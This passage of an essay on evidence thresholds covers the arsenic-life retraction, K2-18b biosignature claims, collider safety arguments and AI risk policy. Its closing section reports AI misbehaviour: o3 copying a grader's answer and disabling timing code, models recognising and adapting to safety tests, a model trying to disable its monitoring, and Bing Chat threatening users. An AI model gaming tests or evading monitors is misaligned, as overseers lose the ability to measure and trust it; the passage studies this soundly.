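*Science* retracted the paper in July 2025. The journal's editors said they now consider retraction appropriate whenever a paper's experiments don't support its main conclusions. They did not allege fraud. Wolfe-Simon and her co-authors objected, saying that they stood by their data and that disputes over what data mean are a normal part of science.

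A retraction warns readers who find the paper but not the later studies. However, many people see retraction as a sign of misconduct, and the two studies had corrected the record 13 years earlier. If a failed conclusion were enough to justify retraction, other journals would have to consider retracting BICEP2's paper on gravitational waves and Bem's article too. Researchers with a surprising result would then have another reason not to publish it.

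The case for retraction is stronger for the arsenic paper than for BICEP2's. The BICEP2 team measured a real pattern and misread its source, but the arsenic experiment itself was flawed if the critics are right about contamination. Even so, a prominent notice linking to the 2012 studies would have warned readers without suggesting misconduct. The OPERA team could more simply post a corrected version of its preprint and leave the old ones available.

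### A scale for signs of life

In 2021 a group led by NASA's chief scientist, James Green, proposed the Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD) scale for reporting possible signs of life beyond Earth. It has seven levels:

| Level | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | They have detected a signal that life is known to produce |
| 2 | It does not come from contamination |
| 3 | Life could produce it in that environment |
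| 4 | All known non-living sources are implausible there |
| 5 | A second, independent sign of life is present |
| 6 | New observations rule out explanations proposed after the announcement |
| 7 | Follow-up observations find further behaviour that life was predicted to show |

The group meant the scale as a starting point for discussion and hoped journalists would use it too, according to Gronstal, writing for NASA's astrobiology programme. Scientists who met to develop the idea produced the *Community Report from the Biosignatures Standards of Evidence Workshop* (2022), which sets out five questions. Is the signal real? Have researchers identified it correctly? Could something other than life produce it? Would life be likely to produce it in that environment? Does independent evidence support the explanation?

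On this scale, a high sigma value helps a claim reach only the first level. This limit suits the search for life, where a real signal can easily have a non-biological cause. But *Life on the Edge* (2025) warns that the public may mistake confidence in the signal for the probability of life.

Officials can also describe a finding in stronger terms than the scale supports. NASA (2025) announced in September that its Perseverance rover had found a potential biosignature, a possible sign of past life, in a Martian rock. The announcement explained the CoLD scale, and a scientist said that explanations that don't involve life remained possible. But it also quoted the agency's acting head, who called the finding "the closest we have ever come to discovering life on Mars".

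### The claim about K2-18b

K2-18b is a planet 124 light years away with 8.6 times the mass of the Earth. When it passes in front of its star, some starlight shines through its atmosphere, where each gas absorbs particular wavelengths. In *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b*, Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues (2025) reported signs of one or both of two related gases, dimethyl sulfide (DMS) and dimethyl disulfide (DMDS). On Earth, DMS comes mainly from marine plankton. The evidence came from a single pass in front of the star, which the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) observed in the mid-infrared for about six hours.

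The paper reported a significance of about 3σ and called for more observations. The University of Cambridge's press release, *Strongest hints yet of biological activity outside the solar system*, went further. It quoted Madhusudhan as saying that an ocean "teeming with life" best fitted the data, although he also said that more data was vital before claiming to have found life. The release put the probability that the observations "occurred by chance" at 0.3%, the same misreading of a p-value that newspapers had made with the Higgs boson.

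The team obtained the 3σ figure by converting a Bayes factor of about 20 in favour of the two gases. Astronomers often make this conversion by taking the formula for the largest Bayes factor a p-value can support and solving it for the p-value. A Bayes factor of 20 gives a p-value of 0.003, or about 3σ. But someone who began with even odds on the gases would still see a 5% chance that they were absent, and someone who began with odds of 1 to 100 that they were present would end with odds of 1 to 5.

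Those odds also assume that the team compared the right explanations. The team first tried a 20-gas model, in which the preference for DMS and DMDS was only 2σ. It then dropped 16 gases that the data did not seem to require, and the preference rose to about 3σ. Welbanks, Nixon and colleagues found in *The Challenges of Detecting Gases in Exoplanet Atmospheres* (2025) that other gases could fit the data equally well, including propyne, a simple hydrocarbon found on Saturn and Jupiter. In their 21-gas model, no single gas reached 2σ.

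They also recall that four analyses of Hubble data had reported water vapour on the same planet, at 3.3σ to 3.9σ, but that JWST later showed the gas was probably methane.

Other astronomers questioned whether there was a signal. Stevenson, Lustig-Yaeger and colleagues (2025), in *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life*, examined how the detector's pixel rows were grouped into wavelengths. Before any grouping, neighbouring measurements differed by an average of 663 parts per million, while the supposed features were about 250 parts per million deep. When they grouped the rows in the way that best suppressed this noise, 87.5% of their fits did not favour DMS or DMDS. *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2025) combined data from three JWST instruments to reach the conclusion in its title. Renyu Hu and colleagues observed four more passages of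 the planet in front of its star, in the near-infrared, and found only marginal evidence for DMS.

Even a firm detection of DMS would not establish that life is present. Chemists have made the gas in the laboratory without living things, and researchers have found it on a comet, as Scientific American's *Why Astronomers Are Not Sold on New Alien Life Claims* points out.

### Where K2-18b stands in late 2026

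The original group has since moved from defending DMS in particular to defending the signal. Pica-Ciamarra, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 650 gases in *A Systematic Search for Trace Molecules in the Atmosphere of Exoplanet K2-18*, and called for further observations to tell the candidates apart.

In September 2026, Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues compared K2-18b with nine other planets in *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets*. Its spectrum resembled those of two other cool planets of similar size (p = 0.02 and 0.03) but not those of the hot or giant ones. They argue that noise would not repeat from planet to planet and that an instrument fault would affect every type of planet, so the features probably come from real gases. They don't claim to know which gases, but DMS, diethyl sulfide and chloroethane passed their test in all five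 versions of the K2-18b data.

The comparison is a sensible test, but p-values of 0.02 and 0.03 are weak support. The matching spectra also came from the original group's two data-processing programs, which were not used on the other seven planets, so a processing error could still explain the similarity.

Other researchers remain unconvinced. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) finds that the observations fit a planet without DMS, and *Organosulfur Chemistry on sub-Neptunes* (2026) calls the statistical evidence for DMS highly disputed.

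In 2025 the Cambridge team estimated that another 16 to 24 hours of JWST time might raise the result to 5σ. By September 2026 nobody had made a second mid-infrared observation of K2-18b, and Binet and colleagues list none as planned. Astronomers have therefore spent more than a year reanalysing the same six hours of data.

### The costs of silence and false alarm

An anomaly can take up a lot of researchers' time even when nobody claims a discovery. Theorists wrote about 500 papers on the 750 GeV bump before it vanished. If each took two physicists a month, which is only a guess, that is more than 80 years of work. Some of it was useful for other problems, but most theorists would have chosen to spend the time differently. Reich describes a similar "rush of theoretical papers" after OPERA's announcement.

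Stevenson and colleagues fear that repeated false claims of extraterrestrial life would erode public trust and push astronomers towards stricter thresholds, making them miss more real signals. This is plausible, though they don't estimate how large the effect would be.

Withholding weak results also does harm, especially in fields where they are normal. Welbanks and colleagues explain that astronomers often plan JWST observations of small planets to reach only about 3σ so they can study more planets. If they published nothing below 5σ, much of this work would never appear, and nobody could combine the weak results or count how many of them failed. It is therefore reasonable to publish a 3σ result in a journal, but harder to defend announcing it publicly as a sign of life, because most readers will never see the reanalyses.

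Under a protocol first adopted in 1989, astronomers who search for signals from alien civilisations should ask other groups to check a candidate signal before announcing it. A similar check could have delayed the K2-18b announcement only briefly, because Welbanks and colleagues released their reanalysis in April 2025, the same month as the press release.

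## Evidence needed to believe and evidence needed to act

Astronomers can wait for more observations of K2-18b before deciding what is in its atmosphere, because nobody has to act on the answer in the meantime. Emergency room doctors can't wait. They treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real heart attack could be fatal. Criminal courts make the opposite choice, letting some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) takes this comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that scientists should also consider the consequences of their errors.

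### Trading one error against the other

In *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, the statisticians Neyman and Pearson (1933) doubted that any test could show whether one particular hypothesis was true. They looked instead for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would rarely lead to mistakes in the long run. One such rule is to reject a hypothesis whenever a measurement exceeds a fixed value.

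Any rule of this kind allows both false positives and false negatives. Neyman and Pearson compared balancing the two to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should require to convict. The answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, and on how dangerous released criminals would be. Mathematicians can show how to control the two risks, but Neyman and Pearson left the balance to the investigator.

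### Whether scientists have to make value judgements

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Rudner (1953) set out what is now known as the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb test would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

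One objection is that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, defended the objection. Suppose a scientist must say whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A doctor may want to give it to a child, and a vet to a pet monkey. The same evidence could be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so no single verdict suits both. If the scientist gives them a probability instead, each can make the right decision.

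Jeffrey admitted that this view had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports hypotheses, and it doesn't resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them. He considered Rudner's reply one of the strongest objections, but answered that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses about probabilities either.

Later philosophers have questioned whether the division of labour works in practice. In *Exploring Inductive Risk*, a review of a book on the subject, Hicks reports that one contributor argues that climate science fails two of the three conditions for Jeffrey's approach, and that two others argue that climate advisers face too many possible policies to lay out the options without making value judgements.

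Jeffrey's main point still seems right, because people with different stakes need different thresholds. Rudner's reply matters most when the probability is very uncertain. If the evidence is consistent with any probability from 0.1% to 10%, a scientist who reports only 1% has made a choice that could change what other people do.

### The costs behind five sigma

Even if scientists only report probabilities, they still have to decide when to announce a discovery. On the day of the Higgs announcement, the philosopher Wayne Myrvold pointed out that evidence builds up gradually, whereas a laboratory either announces a discovery or waits. If a correct announcement brings a benefit B compared with waiting, and a false one does harm H, announcing is worthwhile when

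probability / (1 − probability) > H/B

Odds of 100 to 1, the target in several earlier examples, therefore suit someone who thinks a false claim is 100 times as bad as a correct one is good. Myrvold adds that these values should affect only the decision to announce. Letting them change how probable the particle seems is wishful thinking.

Physicists' reasons for the five-sigma rule concern both the strength of the evidence and the consequences of a mistake. The philosopher Kent Staley lists six in *On the Five Sigma Standard in Particle Physics*, including the look-elsewhere effect, which affects the strength of the evidence, and the fear that a mistake would lead to a loss of public funding. Joe Incandela, who led CMS, gave another reason. A result can easily lose one sigma as data arrive, and a 5σ result would still be solid at 4σ, but a 4σ result would become marginal at 3σ.

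Staley (2017), in *Pragmatic warrant for frequentist statistical practice*, uses the consequences of error and delay to explain why physicists wanted more than 3σ for the Higgs boson but did not insist on 8σ. Once CERN announced the particle, other physicists would build on it, and anyone who doubted it would have to explain why. A false claim would therefore have done a lot of damage, but delaying a correct one would have held up research that depended on it.

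This partly answers Lindley's question about why the threshold was so high, but Staley accepts that it doesn't explain why it was set at five sigma specifically. He also calls some of the evidence about physicists' motives speculative, because they rarely discuss the consequences of error in their papers. He would like them to discuss these openly.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

For a precaution, the costs can lead to a much lower threshold. Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L. A precaution costs C and would prevent a fraction r of that loss. The expected cost of doing nothing is pL, and the expected cost of taking the precaution is C + (1 − r)pL. The precaution is cheaper when

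p > C/(rL)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of harm above which the precaution is worth its cost.

Suppose a town can put up a temporary flood barrier for $200,000. A flood would cause $20 million of damage, and the barrier would prevent half of it. The action threshold is a flood probability of 200,000/(0.5 × 20,000,000), or 2%. If the town put up the barrier each time the probability was exactly 2%, it would do so an average of 50 times for each flood. It would spend $10 million to prevent $10 million of damage, and 49 of the 50 alarms would be false.

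A scientist who waited for odds of 100 to 1 would want a 99% probability of a flood. If the odds of a flood are normally 1 to 1,000, a forecast with a Bayes factor of about 20 justifies the barrier, but reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes a Bayes factor of 100,000. By the earlier formula for an exact prediction, these Bayes factors correspond to about 2.5σ and 4.8σ. The town should act on evidence too weak to count as a discovery, even while believing that a flood is unlikely.

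The same reasoning applies to opportunities. Jeffrey cites Socrates, who argued that people should seek knowledge even if they might never find it. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort of looking for it, looking makes sense even when the probability of finding it is only about 0.001.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

A precaution can also cause harm. If the town's barrier pushed floodwater onto its neighbours and did $5 million of damage there, the net saving would fall to $5 million and the threshold would double to 4%. In Rudner's drug example, if a safe drug were rejected, patients who needed it could die. The cost C should include all such harms, but the people taking a precaution may not notice the harm it does to others.

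The threshold also becomes tiny when the loss is enormous. If a disaster would kill 8 billion people, a precaution that was certain to prevent it but would kill one person would be worthwhile whenever the disaster's probability was above 1 in 8 billion. Anyone could then justify almost any demand by inventing a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price thinks the remedy is to rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning. This helps with technical risks that specialists have studied, but helps less when nobody has a good record of predicting such events.

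Ignoring probabilities would lead to worse decisions. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the minimax rule, under which people choose the action with the least bad worst outcome. The town's worst outcome is a loss of $20 million without the barrier and $10.2 million with it, so a town following this rule would put up the barrier every day, whatever the forecast. Jeffrey objects that the rule treats nature as an opponent who wants to do us as much harm as possible.

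People can also imagine a great many catastrophes, which creates a look-elsewhere effect. Suppose 1 in 1,000 imagined catastrophes is real, and a preliminary study raises an alarm for 80% of the real ones and 1% of the others. A government that investigates 1,000 can expect about 10 false alarms and 0.8 real ones. Each alarm then has about a 7% chance of being real, which is still above the town's 2% threshold. But if only 1 in 100,000 is real, the chance falls to 0.08%, and no precaution would be worthwhile at that threshold. Someone who studies a single danger can easily forget how many other alarms people have raised.

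Finally, waiting for information may be better than acting at once. Suppose the probability of a flood is 3% and a perfect forecast will arrive tomorrow:

| The town's choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | $600,000 |
| Put up the barrier now | $500,000 |
| Wait for the forecast, with time to put up the barrier | $306,000 |

Waiting is the cheapest choice even though the probability is above the action threshold. It is still cheaper unless there is more than about a two-thirds chance that a flood would arrive before the forecast. Real forecasts are imperfect, which makes waiting less attractive, and for some dangers the first clear evidence would be the disaster itself.

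### What a record without failures shows

People often defend a risky activity by pointing out that nothing has gone wrong so far. If each trial has a probability p of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who report operations with no deaths, provided n is above 30.

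| Trials without a failure | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |

A surgeon with 100 successful operations can therefore rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 1%. As with p-values, this doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 3%.

The Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger exploded in January 1986. That record put the risk of losing a crew on any one flight below about 12%, with 95% confidence. Price recalls that NASA's managers put the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so the record could not show which group was right. Confirming the managers' figure with the same confidence would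 have taken about 300,000 safe flights.

The record was also misleading because none of those flights had taken off in such cold weather. The night before the launch, engineers who had worked on the booster rockets warned that cold could make the rockets' seals fail. One NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" A delay would have done little harm compared with the loss of seven lives, so the engineers did not need to be nearly certain.

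The 3/n rule can also be too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism builds up when people combine several of these bounds. If ten parts of a machine each pass 300 tests, adding their 1% bounds gives a 10% risk that at least one will fail. But if the combined risk were that high, a clean record for all ten parts would be almost impossible. The correct 95% bound for the whole machine is about 1%.

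### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Before the LHC started up in 2008, some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the planet. Others worried about strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself, or about a change in the vacuum that would spread through the universe. Nobody could safely run the collider millions of times beforehand to measure these risks.

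Physicists replied that such collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, and the Moon has survived. This is the 3/n argument with a very large n. Like the argument from the shuttle's record, it depends on whether past trials resemble the new ones.

A cosmic ray strikes matter that is almost at rest, so anything it creates flies off at high speed and may pass through without doing harm. In a collider, by contrast, two beams meet head-on and could create something slow enough to stay. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how physicists addressed this difference when they assessed the risk from strange matter before RHIC, a collider at Brookhaven, opened. They considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic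 fields would slow any strange matter these collisions produced, and it would end up in new stars and destroy them. The physicists used the number of exploding stars to calculate a risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

Five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the reasoning. People can live only on planets that have survived, so they would find the Earth intact even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets formed and put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year. Their objection also weakens the evidence from the LHC's own safe record since then.

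Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made at the LHC would be safe, each of which would still apply if the one before it failed. Several theories predict that tiny black holes would decay at once. If they didn't decay, those made by cosmic rays should keep an electric charge and so stop inside the Earth, where they would already have done any harm they could. And if they were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter during the Earth's natural lifetime or have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

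### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues pointed out that a calculated risk assumes the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the real risk is about one in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the possible flaw, just as the chance of a hidden fault limited the strength of OPERA's evidence for faster-than-light neutrinos. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to support such a number.

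Ord and colleagues estimate from journal retraction rates that at least 1 paper in 1,000 has a serious flaw. They note that experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The RHIC calculation had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error at each step would give the whole calculation a 0.3% chance of a flaw.

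The harder number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. With the 6.5 billion people then alive, it makes an enormous difference:

| Chance of a flaw | Chance of catastrophe if there is one | Overall risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 6,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15% | 1.5 in 10 million | about 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 6.5 |
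| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.65 |

Ord and colleagues thought it overconfident to put this chance below 0.15% without a further argument. But a flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion. Tegmark and Bostrom found a real flaw, yet their corrected limit was lower than the original. This single case is weak evidence, but it suggests that many flaws would leave the danger as remote as before.

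Ord and colleagues also respond to the objection that doubts about an argument could lower the risk as easily as raise it. They reply that this can't be true when the calculated risk is already almost zero. Another objection is that the problem has no solution because any argument might be flawed. They answer that independent arguments can make the remaining doubt much smaller. If Giddings and Mangano's three arguments each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The true chance is probably higher because the arguments share some physics.

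A third objection is that the same reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. The reply works less well for the LHC, because physicists had at least described ways a collision might cause a disaster.

The action threshold differs between two possible responses, a further safety review and abandoning the collider. Suppose a review would cost $10 million, roughly what American regulators will spend to prevent one death, and would prevent half of any real danger. It would be worthwhile if the risk exceeded about 3 in 10 billion, as it does in the first three rows of the table. Abandoning a collider that cost about $5 billion would be worthwhile only if the risk exceeded about 8 in 100 million, as it does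 in the first two rows. This second threshold leaves out the value of the collider's discoveries.

Ord and colleagues wanted more analysis before physicists relied on the safety report. For future assessments, they suggest that one team estimate the risk, another try to show that the danger is real, and each criticise the other's work. The second team would be most useful if it included people who didn't share the first team's theories and models, since a mistake in shared ones could mislead both teams.

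## Standards of evidence in decisions about AI risk

Physicists could reassure people about the Large Hadron Collider because cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions for billions of years. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems more capable than today's. Some researchers think such systems could help people make weapons of mass destruction, or could escape human control, while others consider a catastrophe very unlikely.

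Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, released in July 2026, similarly warns that clear evidence may come too late for anyone to act on it.

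### Three claims that need different evidence

The debate mixes together at least three claims, and the statistical tools of physics and psychology suit them to different degrees:

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Sigma | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model has a dangerous ability or tendency | It adds nothing to existing tools, or never behaves that way | Applies | Applies |
| A system is safe enough to release | Its risk is above an agreed limit | Applies to whatever testers can measure | Applies if they can estimate how often a dangerous system would pass |
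| Future AI is likely to cause a catastrophe | None that predicts a distribution of results | Doesn't apply | Possible for a single piece of evidence, but rests on judgement |

Researchers can test whether an AI model has a dangerous ability with an ordinary experiment. Suppose they ask novices to plan a difficult laboratory procedure, and give half of them the model and the other half only the internet. Under the null hypothesis, both groups do equally well. If the model doubles the success rate from 20% to 40%, a trial with 20 people in each group will miss the effect more than half the time at a significance threshold of 0.05. Finding no effect in such a trial is therefore weak evidence that the model is harmless.

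A tendency can be easier to establish. One well-documented case refutes the claim that a model never tries to switch off its monitoring, much as six events were enough to show that the W boson exists. Researchers may have tried thousands of prompts to find that case, but they need to correct for this only if they want to know how common the behaviour is, not whether any prompt can produce it. A rate measured on the most successful prompts is a poor guide to how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

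Neither kind of finding needs five-sigma evidence. A claim that a new model is better at chemistry than the last one doesn't contradict any well-tested theory, and researchers can usually repeat the test within weeks.

### Ruling out danger instead of proving it

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and extra safeguards against weapons-related requests, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic's rules required these measures for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In one trial, people with access to the model produced plans for acquiring a bioweapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as plans by people with only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model could provide such help. Bengio and colleagues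 report that multiple companies added safeguards that year for the same reason.

A "cannot rule out" rule reverses the usual null hypothesis. Like physicists excluding a Higgs boson, a company must show that its test results would be improbable if the model were dangerous.

When the null hypothesis is reversed, a company no longer benefits from running a weak test. Suppose 20% of the novices succeed in both groups. With 20 people in each, the 95% upper bound on the model's effect is about 21 percentage points, so the researchers can't rule out a doubling. Lowering the bound to 5 points would take about 350 people per group. A company that runs a small trial will probably find no significant effect, and under the usual null hypothesis it can then release the model. Under the reversed one, it has to add safeguards or pay for a larger trial.

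The rule works only if someone decides in advance how much extra danger is too much, because no trial can rule out every increase, however small. In July 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This is true, but it is also true of most powerful technologies, so a useful rule has to name a limit that a good test could show was met. The limit should also depend on the precaution. Adding a filter is far less burdensome than withholding a model, so weaker evidence can justify it.

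The law has only partly adopted this approach. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but the developer can contest this. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the Bengio report. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made large developers publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risk. Legislators defined this as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Neither law sets a sigma threshold or a maximum probability. Companies mostly choose their own thresholds, and 12 published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

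American officials have also asked companies for time to test models. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" so that the government could assess it, and released it to the public on 9 July 2026. Officials had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their hacking abilities. A short delay like this does little harm and may settle whether a model is safe to release.

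### When the test is wrong

AI evaluations also have systematic errors. Reversing the null hypothesis protects against mistakes caused by small samples, but not against a test that makes every model look safer than it is.

Some errors come from the grader, the software that scores a model's work. In 2025 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. In one run, the model found the correct answer the grader had already computed, returned it as its own, and disabled part of the code that measured the time. Its excellent score therefore did not measure its ability to speed up programs.

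Many graders are AI models, and they make mistakes too. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of its runs, and the grader catches every case but also flags 1% of the harmless runs. In 10,000 runs it will flag about 110, of which only 10 are real, so the apparent rate of misbehaviour is 11 times the true rate. People can correct this by reading the flagged runs, but misbehaviour that the grader misses is harder to find, because nobody reads the thousands of runs it passed.

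Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. According to AIAIAI.FYI's news page *AI safety*, OpenAI said in December 2026 that newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. In 2025, Anthropic tried to measure the problem by suppressing the internal activity linked to detecting tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that the ordinary tests had overstated how well it behaves.

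A dangerous model may pass safety tests because it recognises them, which limits the evidence a pass can provide, just as a possible hidden fault limited OPERA's evidence for faster-than-light neutrinos. Suppose the odds that a model is dangerous are 1 to 10 before testing, every safe model passes, and a dangerous one has a 10% chance of recognising the tests and therefore passing. A pass then has a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of safety and lowers the odds of danger to 1 to 100. Ten thousand more questions of the same type would not lower the odds further. Testers would need a different kind of evidence, such as an examination of the model's internal workings or close monitoring after release.

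### How much evidence should a policy need?

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that AI policy should follow scientific understanding, and that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before making major policy commitments. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument that year when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard makes governments systematically neglect some risks. Researchers study what they can easily measure, and companies control much of the relevant information. After users found in 2023 that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Casper and colleagues also note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research as a way to delay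 regulation. They criticise Bommasani's group for proposing vague milestones and for leaving out five authors' ties to companies.

Tobacco companies delayed action on smoking by demanding more evidence after researchers had already found a great deal of harm. A demand for evidence can therefore be misused, but that doesn't mean the evidence on AI is already sufficient. Much of the argument about loss of control over AI is still about harm that hasn't happened.

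Casper and colleagues more usefully distinguish two types of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process rules govern how developers work, as nutrition labels do. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for process rules, including registering models, reporting incidents, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. They admit that such rules could lead to stricter ones later, but say this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers.

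The two camps disagree mainly over restrictions and are fairly close on process rules. Supporters of evidence-based policy also want more testing before release, more disclosure and legal protection for outside researchers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise asks for reporting rules that would generate evidence.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue that extraordinary government measures against AI risk need strong justification. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they give three signs that a measure is "extraordinary": it restricts people because of harm that hasn't yet occurred, it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or it bypasses normal democratic procedures. The more of these signs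 a measure has, they argue, the stronger its justification should be. They place voluntary testing before release low on this scale and a licensing system for models much higher.

They would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could, for example, screen orders for synthetic DNA and help hospitals fix their software. Such measures would be useful even if AI posed little danger, so justifying them takes less evidence. They may not be enough against a system that can plan around them.

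### Can anyone say how likely a catastrophe is?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that forecasters have no good way to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Car insurers estimate risk from past accidents, but there is no similar set of past events for extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids with physics, but no comparable theory covers AI. Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on personal judgement.

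Those judgements differ enormously. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasters with strong records | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

A forecaster's record can't settle who is right about AI risk, because someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million could still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

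Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use these probabilities to justify restricting AI. They place the burden of evidence on people who want restrictions, because they think a government should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A reader replied that if the probabilities are this unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk.

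The reply is fair, because a government that takes no precautions is also acting on a view of the risk, even if that view is unstated. How much the spread of estimates matters depends on the decision. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, as in the collider example, a programme that cost $1 billion and removed a hundredth of the extinction risk would be worthwhile at any probability of extinction above about 1 in 800,000. If the programme cost $1 trillion, the threshold would be about 0.13%, which is below both medians in the table but above the lowest forecasts.

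These thresholds assume that the programme works, which may be the weakest part of the calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would create single points of failure. If a restriction is as likely to raise the risk by a hundredth as to lower it by the same amount, no probability of catastrophe can justify its cost. People who favour restrictions therefore need evidence about the effects of those restrictions as well as about the danger.

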